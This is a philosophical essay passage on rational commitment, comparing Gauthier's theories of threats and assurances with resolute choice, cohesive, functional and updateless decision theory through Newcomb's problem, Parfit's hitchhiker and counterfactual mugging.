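Gauthier's early theory covered threats as well as promises. In 1984 he defended nuclear deterrence by arguing that if it is rational to intend to retaliate, it is rational to retaliate. His 1994 example of a threat involves two farms that share a lane to the public road. The farmer at the far end stops helping to maintain the lane, expecting his neighbour to do all the work, and the neighbour threatens to let it go to ruin.

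Some invented figures show the difficulty. Suppose that sharing the work costs the neighbour $1,000 a year, doing it all costs him $2,000, and having no usable lane costs him $5,000. Suppose also that a sincere threat works nine times in ten. His expected cost if he threatens is 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $5,000, or $1,400. If he doesn't threaten, he ends up doing all the work for $2,000. Threatening is the better plan, and it would be even if it worked only four times in five. (It breaks even at three in four.)

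Now suppose the threat fails. He loses $5,000 if he carries it out and $2,000 if he backs down and mends the lane himself. Carrying out the threat can no longer deter anyone, so it just costs him $3,000 more than backing down. If it is always rational to do what a rational plan requires, he should still leave the lane unmended.

Gauthier gave up this conclusion in 1994, and with it his earlier defence of deterrence, which he admitted was "personally somewhat embarrassing". His new rule uses the idea that an act is "intentionally compatible" with what the agent has done before if she could have done those earlier things while consciously intending the later act. Staying at home is compatible with having bought a plane ticket, because you can buy one without intending to use it. Failing to help is incompatible with having sincerely promised to help, because you can't make such a promise while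 intending not to keep it.

Gauthier tries two simple versions of the rule and rejects both. If a rational act had to be compatible with your earlier acts, you would have to keep a foolish promise to meet someone when you needed the time to prepare for an important interview. If it had to be compatible only with your earlier *rational* acts, you could offer $100 for something, realize the seller would have taken $50, and refuse to pay because the offer had been a mistake, so nobody who knew this about you would sell you anything.

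In the version he settles on, the agent asks, when the time comes to act, how well she can expect her life to go if she does the best act compatible with her commitment, and how well she would have expected it to go if she had made no such commitment. If keeping the commitment leaves her at least as well off, she should do the best compatible act. If it leaves her worse off, the commitment has proved foolish, and she should do whatever is now best. The table applies this test to four cases, using Greene's figures for the harvest and the invented ones for the lane.

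| | Keep to the plan | Abandon it now | Never have adopted it | Rational act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest, after the neighbour has helped | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | Keep |
| Toxin, after the money has arrived | $1,000,000 and a day's illness | $1,000,000 | $0 | Keep |
| Lane, after the threat has worked | −$1,000 | no reason to | −$2,000 | Nothing left to carry out |
| Lane, after the threat has failed | −$5,000 | −$2,000 | −$2,000 | Abandon |

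In the harvest and toxin cases, the agent would be better off abandoning the plan than keeping to it, but under Gauthier's rule she should instead compare keeping to it with never having adopted it. Likewise, an agent in the open-box Newcomb problem who had committed herself to one-boxing and found the box full should leave the $1,000. If the predictor had made a mistake and she found the box empty, her commitment would have failed, as the threat did, and she should take the $1,000.

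Assurances pass the test and failed threats don't because they have to be carried out in different circumstances. The farmer has to return the help only if his assurance has worked and the neighbour has come, which gives him no reason to regret giving it. The owner of the lane has to carry out his threat only if it has failed, and by then he knows he would have been better off not making it. He can foresee that carrying it out would then be irrational, and he can't sincerely intend what he expects to be irrational, so he can't sincerely make the threat.

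The rule also excludes some assurances that look worth giving. In one of Gauthier's examples, exchanging help is worth 8 to you with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, while working alone is worth 5. The exchange has an expected value of 6.4, so you would like to promise your help. But if you are unlucky, keeping the promise leaves you with 0 when you could have had 5, so you would not keep it. The most you can promise is to help if things turn out well. Your neighbour would expect 8 from that promise and 9 from working alone, so he turns you down.

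Gauthier argues that carrying out a failed threat can still be rational if it is part of a general policy. Say a landowner shares ten lanes with ten neighbours, at the invented prices above, and threatens all of them. Nine give in and one doesn't. If she carries out the failed threat, her total cost is $14,000, compared with $20,000 if she had never had a policy of making threats. So it is rational for her to carry it out and lose the tenth lane, even though mending the lane would save her $3,000. But if losing it would cost her more than $11,000, she would be worse off than with no policy, and she should back down. For the same reason, Gauthier thinks that no rational agent can sincerely make what he calls an apocalyptic threat, one that would bring utter disaster on her if it failed.

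The coconut case becomes a problem again once policies are included. The man on the island is alive because of his policy of ignoring threats. Even if he refuses the coconut and dies, he has lived longer than he would have without the policy, so the revised rule seems to require him to refuse. Gauthier's limit on apocalyptic threats doesn't help, because it applies only when the disaster outweighs all the benefits the policy has brought.

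MacIntosh, by contrast, objects to the revision because it rules out sincere threats. A country that can't sincerely threaten to retaliate will never have to carry out a disastrous threat, but that was unlikely anyway, and the country may be nearly certain to be attacked. By Gauthier's own test, the better way of deliberating is the one that makes an agent's life go better, and MacIntosh thinks an agent who can threaten can expect to do better. He also finds the revised theory inconsistent. Under it, an agent should not intend to retaliate, but she should take any step that would make her life go better, which might include having someone brainwash her into wanting to retaliate.

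Gauthier concedes that a rational agent may lose because she cannot make a threat that would have saved her. He concludes that no account of reasons can guarantee that her life will go best "as judged from every temporal perspective". The threat over the lane was worth making given the odds beforehand, but not worth carrying out given what the person who made it knew afterwards. In 1994 Gauthier treated the later judgement as decisive.

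## Choosing the moment from which a plan is judged

The question of when to judge a plan also affects Gauthier's earlier rule. Greene objects that the rule requires an agent to follow the plan that was best at some earlier time but doesn't specify which time. In Newcomb's problem, the best plan is to one-box until the prediction is made and to two-box afterwards. If the predictor acted last week and the agent judges her plans from five minutes before she chooses, Gauthier's rule gives the same answer as straightforward maximization.

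### The hitchhiker

An example from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shows the difference. Parfit imagines that his car breaks down in a desert at midnight and the only other driver nearby is a stranger. He offers her a large reward to rescue him, but he can't pay until he gets home, and he can't lie convincingly. If he always does what is best for him at the time, he won't pay once he is home. He knows this and the stranger can tell, so she has no reason to help.

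Greene spells out the story's assumptions. The traveller cares only about getting home and keeping his money, he can't bind himself to pay, and the stranger can't punish him if he doesn't. Say the reward is $1,000 and the rescue is worth $1,000,000 to him. The stranger has a 90% chance of rescuing a traveller who would pay and a 10% chance of rescuing one who wouldn't. Before the stranger decides, a plan to pay is worth 0.9 × $999,000, or $899,100, and a plan not to pay is worth $100,000. Once the traveller is home, paying costs him $1,000 and gains him nothing.

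Like the farmer's case, this is an open-box Newcomb problem. The rescue corresponds to the million, the reward to the thousand, and arriving home to seeing that the box is full.

Even so, many people think the traveller should pay but that someone who can see the million should take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, suggest that this difference comes from how the stories are told, since death in the desert is vivid and refusing to pay betrays someone who saved your life. They conclude that such intuitions deserve little trust. But if paying seems right because of gratitude, the traveller's case gives little support to one-boxing, since nobody owes the predictor anything.

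### Resolutions and strategies

The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed that an agent should judge a plan from the moment she resolves to follow it, an approach he called resolute choice. The traveller sees in the desert that paying is the best plan, resolves to pay, and later acts on that resolution. Greene compares the resolution to an anchor that the agent drops in time.

Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) describes a game that McClennen used to show the advantage of being resolute. Row moves first and Column second. If Row trusts Column and she doesn't exploit him, he gets 4 and she gets 3. If she does exploit him, she gets 4 and he gets 1. Row expects her to exploit him, so he protects himself and they get 2 each. Column could pay for a device that prevents her from exploiting him, which might leave her with 2.8. If she is resolute, she can get the full 3 without the device,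 but only if Row can tell that she is resolute.

Resolute choice fails when the agent has no warning. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, she first hears about the prediction when she is offered the boxes, so she has had no chance to make a resolution. Under McClennen's theory, she then takes both boxes and probably gets $1,000. Greene credits Chrisoula Andreou with the point that a rule requiring an actual commitment will sometimes do worse than one that allows a hypothetical commitment. McClennen suggested in a footnote that what an agent *would* have resolved might matter too, but he didn't develop the idea.

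Christopher Meacham did so in 2010 with what he called cohesive decision theory. His agent follows the comprehensive strategy that she would have chosen for herself from the standpoint of her initial credences, which on one reading are her degrees of belief before she had any evidence. A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem she could face. Its value is

CoEU(*CS*) = Σᵢ *ic*(*w*ᵢ : *CS*) × *u*(*w*ᵢ)

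Here *CS* is the strategy, each *w*ᵢ is a way the world might be, and *u*(*w*ᵢ) is that world's utility. *ic*(*w*ᵢ : *CS*) is the agent's initial credence in that world on the supposition that she follows the strategy. Meacham leaves open whether the supposition is causal or evidential.

Greene finds a problem with each reading. On the evidential reading, the theory gives the wrong answer in the case of Susan, whose smoking is only a sign of her risk of cancer. On the causal reading, the value of a one-boxing strategy depends on whether the prediction has already happened. Suppose the predictor acts at noon on 1 July 2017. An agent with no evidence doesn't know whether it is before or after noon. If the predictor is almost perfect, one-boxing gains her about $999,000 if it is before noon and costs her $1,000 if it is after. So she should one-box only if her credence that it is before noon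 is above 0.001.

That threshold is low only because $1,000 is small compared with $1,000,000. If the traveller had to pay $500,000 for his rescue, his credence that the stranger had not yet decided would have to be above 0.5. It is hard to say what someone with no evidence should believe about the date, and strange that his decision should depend on that belief.

Greene's own solution, proposed in 2013, was to judge plans from "the beginning", because judging from any later moment, even one before the choice, can leave out an earlier prediction. In his example, one psychologist pays $1,000,000 to people she expects to refuse $1,000, but an even earlier psychologist has paid $1,000,000,000 to people he expected to accept it. The best plan is to refuse if judged from between the two predictions, but to accept if judged from before both, and people who accept usually end up far richer.

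The beginning could mean the beginning of the agent's life, but then a prediction made just after her birth would count and one made just before it wouldn't. Greene therefore leaned towards the beginning of everything. In 2018 he took a different view of predictions made before an agent was born. On that view, her way of deciding can't have caused them, so her winnings would measure the success of whatever produced her, not how well she decides.

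### Fixing the output of a function

Greene suggests that functional decision theory might avoid the problem about dates. On this theory, an agent should choose as if fixing the output of her decision function wherever that function is computed or predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares, who developed the theory at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explain it with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both are working, both will show 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048. Neither calculator causes the other's answer, but it makes no sense to imagine one answer changing while the other stays the same.

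They argue that a choice and an accurate prediction of it are linked in the same way, because the predictor has a working model of the agent's reasoning. They call this link "subjunctive dependence", which in these cases is logical dependence on the same function. Correlation isn't enough, since if both calculators happen to be pink, buying a green one instead wouldn't have changed the colour of the other. Susan's illness doesn't depend on her decision in this way, so she can smoke.

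Slightly simplified, the causal and functional rules are:

- causal: choose the act *a* that maximizes E[*V* | do(act = *a*), *x*]
- functional: choose the act *a* that maximizes E[*V* | do(*F*(*x*) = *a*)]

*V* is the value of the outcome, *x* is what the agent has observed, and *F* is her decision function. "Do" means setting one thing and working out what changes as a result. Under the causal rule, the agent imagines a different act and leaves the prediction as it was, while under the functional rule she imagines a different output of *F*, which changes both the act and the prediction.

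The two rules also treat observations differently. A causal theorist who sees the million takes it as given. A functional theorist uses what she sees to identify the output she is choosing, which is her function's response to a full box. Her expected values are then almost the same as a one-boxer's in the closed-box version, so she leaves the $1,000. She reasons that if she were someone who took both boxes, she would probably be looking at an empty one. An evidential theorist would pay for a blindfold, because she takes both boxes if she can see the million.

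Logical dependence is the main thing the functional theory adds to Gauthier's. Gauthier needs an earlier moment when the agent's disposition or plan could have influenced the predictor, but the functional theorist doesn't, so it makes no difference whether the agent had any warning.

Martin Gardner devised a version of the problem that shows how strange this is. The box contains a large number, and the agent wins the million if the number is prime. The predictor chose a prime only if it expected her to one-box. She can't change whether a number is prime. Yudkowsky agrees, but says that in the same sense nobody can change their own decision. He prefers to say that the decision *determines* the outcome. A two-boxer can reply that "determines" is just a new word for a power the agent doesn't have.

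The theory also has a technical difficulty, because an agent comparing her options has to imagine her function producing an output that it doesn't produce. This is like imagining that 6288 and 1048 don't add up to 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of this kind of reasoning. They also say the theory's largest open problem may be working out from observation what depends on a decision in this way.

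The main objection is that it is unclear when two processes compute the same function. The philosopher William MacAskill raised it in 2019 with his own pair of calculators. One is ordinary, and the other comes from a foreign country and shows a minus sign exactly where the first would not. The foreign calculator may compute different answers, or people there may use the sign to mean "plus". MacAskill argues that nothing in the machines themselves determines which is the case.

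He also objects that the theory makes the right choice change too abruptly. Suppose a predictor relies only on nationality, because Scots tend to one-box and the English don't. It isn't computing the agent's decision function, so under the theory she should take both boxes. If the predictor instead simulates her brain, it is computing that function, and she should one-box. Somewhere between these methods, a tiny improvement in the predictor would reverse the answer.

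A defender can reply that it doesn't matter whether the two functions are really the same. The calculators match once someone relabels the signs, and an agent only needs a match that she can check and use to her advantage. The abrupt change then comes where the predictor starts to track her decision and not just her nationality. This reply makes the theory easier to apply, but it makes what is rational for an agent depend on which matches she can find. It also leaves Gauthier's own cases unclear. The farmer's neighbour judges him by his face and past behaviour, and the neighbour probably isn't computing the farmer's decision function even roughly. Gauthier's explanation fits this case better, since the farmer's settled character causes both the neighbour's judgement and the farmer's later act.

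Yudkowsky and Soares write that their agents always act as they would have precommitted to act, which is close to Gauthier's earlier rule. But there is little evidence that they got the idea from him. They mention him once, in a list of writers whose ideas are "reminiscent of FDT", and cite *Assure and Threaten*, the article in which he moved away from the position most like theirs. Yudkowsky's 2010 paper discusses McClennen and lists Parfit's book among its references, but it neither discusses nor cites Gauthier.

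### Judging from the prior

Wei Dai set out updateless decision theory in 2009 on the online forum LessWrong. An updateless agent chooses a policy, a rule for what to do given each thing she might observe. She follows the policy that looks best from her prior, meaning her beliefs before she learns which situation she is in. *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, on the reference site Arbital, describes functional decision theory as updateless because its agent also chooses policies.

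An updateless agent, like an agent who follows Meacham's theory, judges a plan from a state of information rather than from a date. But the updateless agent treats the connection between her policy and the prediction as logical, so she doesn't have to ask whether the prediction has already been made.

Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging, also from 2009, shows how much this can require of an agent. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it gives you $10,000, but only if it expects that you would have paid $100 on tails. On tails, it asks you for the $100. You first hear about this after the coin has landed tails. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950. An updateless agent pays even though paying now gains it nothing. The traveller who pays his rescuer has at least got home, whereas here the benefit went to a version of the agent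 that saw heads and never existed.

The table compares the theories. "Derived" marks a verdict worked out from the theory's rule rather than taken from its supporters or critics. The threat is the one over the shared lane, with the same invented costs and a nine-in-ten chance of success.

| | Causal decision theory | Gauthier's earlier rule, judged in advance | Gauthier's 1994 rule | Resolute choice | Updateless decision theory |
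|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-box Newcomb, no warning | Two-box | One-box | Two-box (derived) | Two-box | One-box |
| Hitchhiker, once home | Don't pay | Pay | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| Threat that has failed | Back down (derived) | Carry it out | Back down | Carry it out (derived) | Carry it out (derived) |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | Don't pay (derived) | Pay (derived) | Don't pay (derived) | Don't pay (derived) | Pay (derived) |

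Some of these verdicts need further assumptions. If the agent has no warning of the problem, the 1994 rule leads her to take both boxes only if it applies only to commitments she has actually made and she otherwise reasons causally. The resolute chooser refuses to pay the mugger because she had no chance to make a resolution. If she had heard about the offer before the toss, she would have resolved to pay and would now do so.

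An earlier commitment would make no difference under the 1994 rule. After tails, keeping it leaves her $100 worse off than if she had never made it, so she should abandon it, just as the owner of the lane should back down. The answer could change if she expected an open-ended run of such offers, because a general policy of paying might leave her better off than having no policy.

The updateless agent carries out the failed threat only if the nine-in-ten chance of success is fixed. Her neighbour might also choose his policies in advance and decide to ignore threats so that nobody bothers to make them. Then it would not be worth threatening him, and she would have no threat to carry out.

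Yudkowsky and Soares discuss this only from the victim's side. A blackmailer demands $1,000 to withhold information whose release would cost the victim $1,000,000, and he blackmails only people he expects to pay. Their agent refuses, even after receiving the blackmail letter, as long as the chance that he mistakenly targets someone who would refuse is below one in a thousand. Being someone who refuses then has an expected cost of less than the $1,000 she would lose by being someone who pays. By the same reasoning, the man on Parfit's island should keep his coconut and die, if people known to ignore threats were threatened rarely enough.

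The 1994 rule and the updateless theory disagree about the threat and the mugging because they differ over whether the agent may take into account that her plan has turned out badly. Gauthier lets her, which costs her the $4,950 that a disposition to pay was worth in advance. The updateless agent keeps that advantage, but she needs a prior from which to judge her policies. Everyone agrees on the odds of a fair coin, but it is much less clear what the farmer, or anyone else, should have believed before learning anything about the people he would have to deal with.
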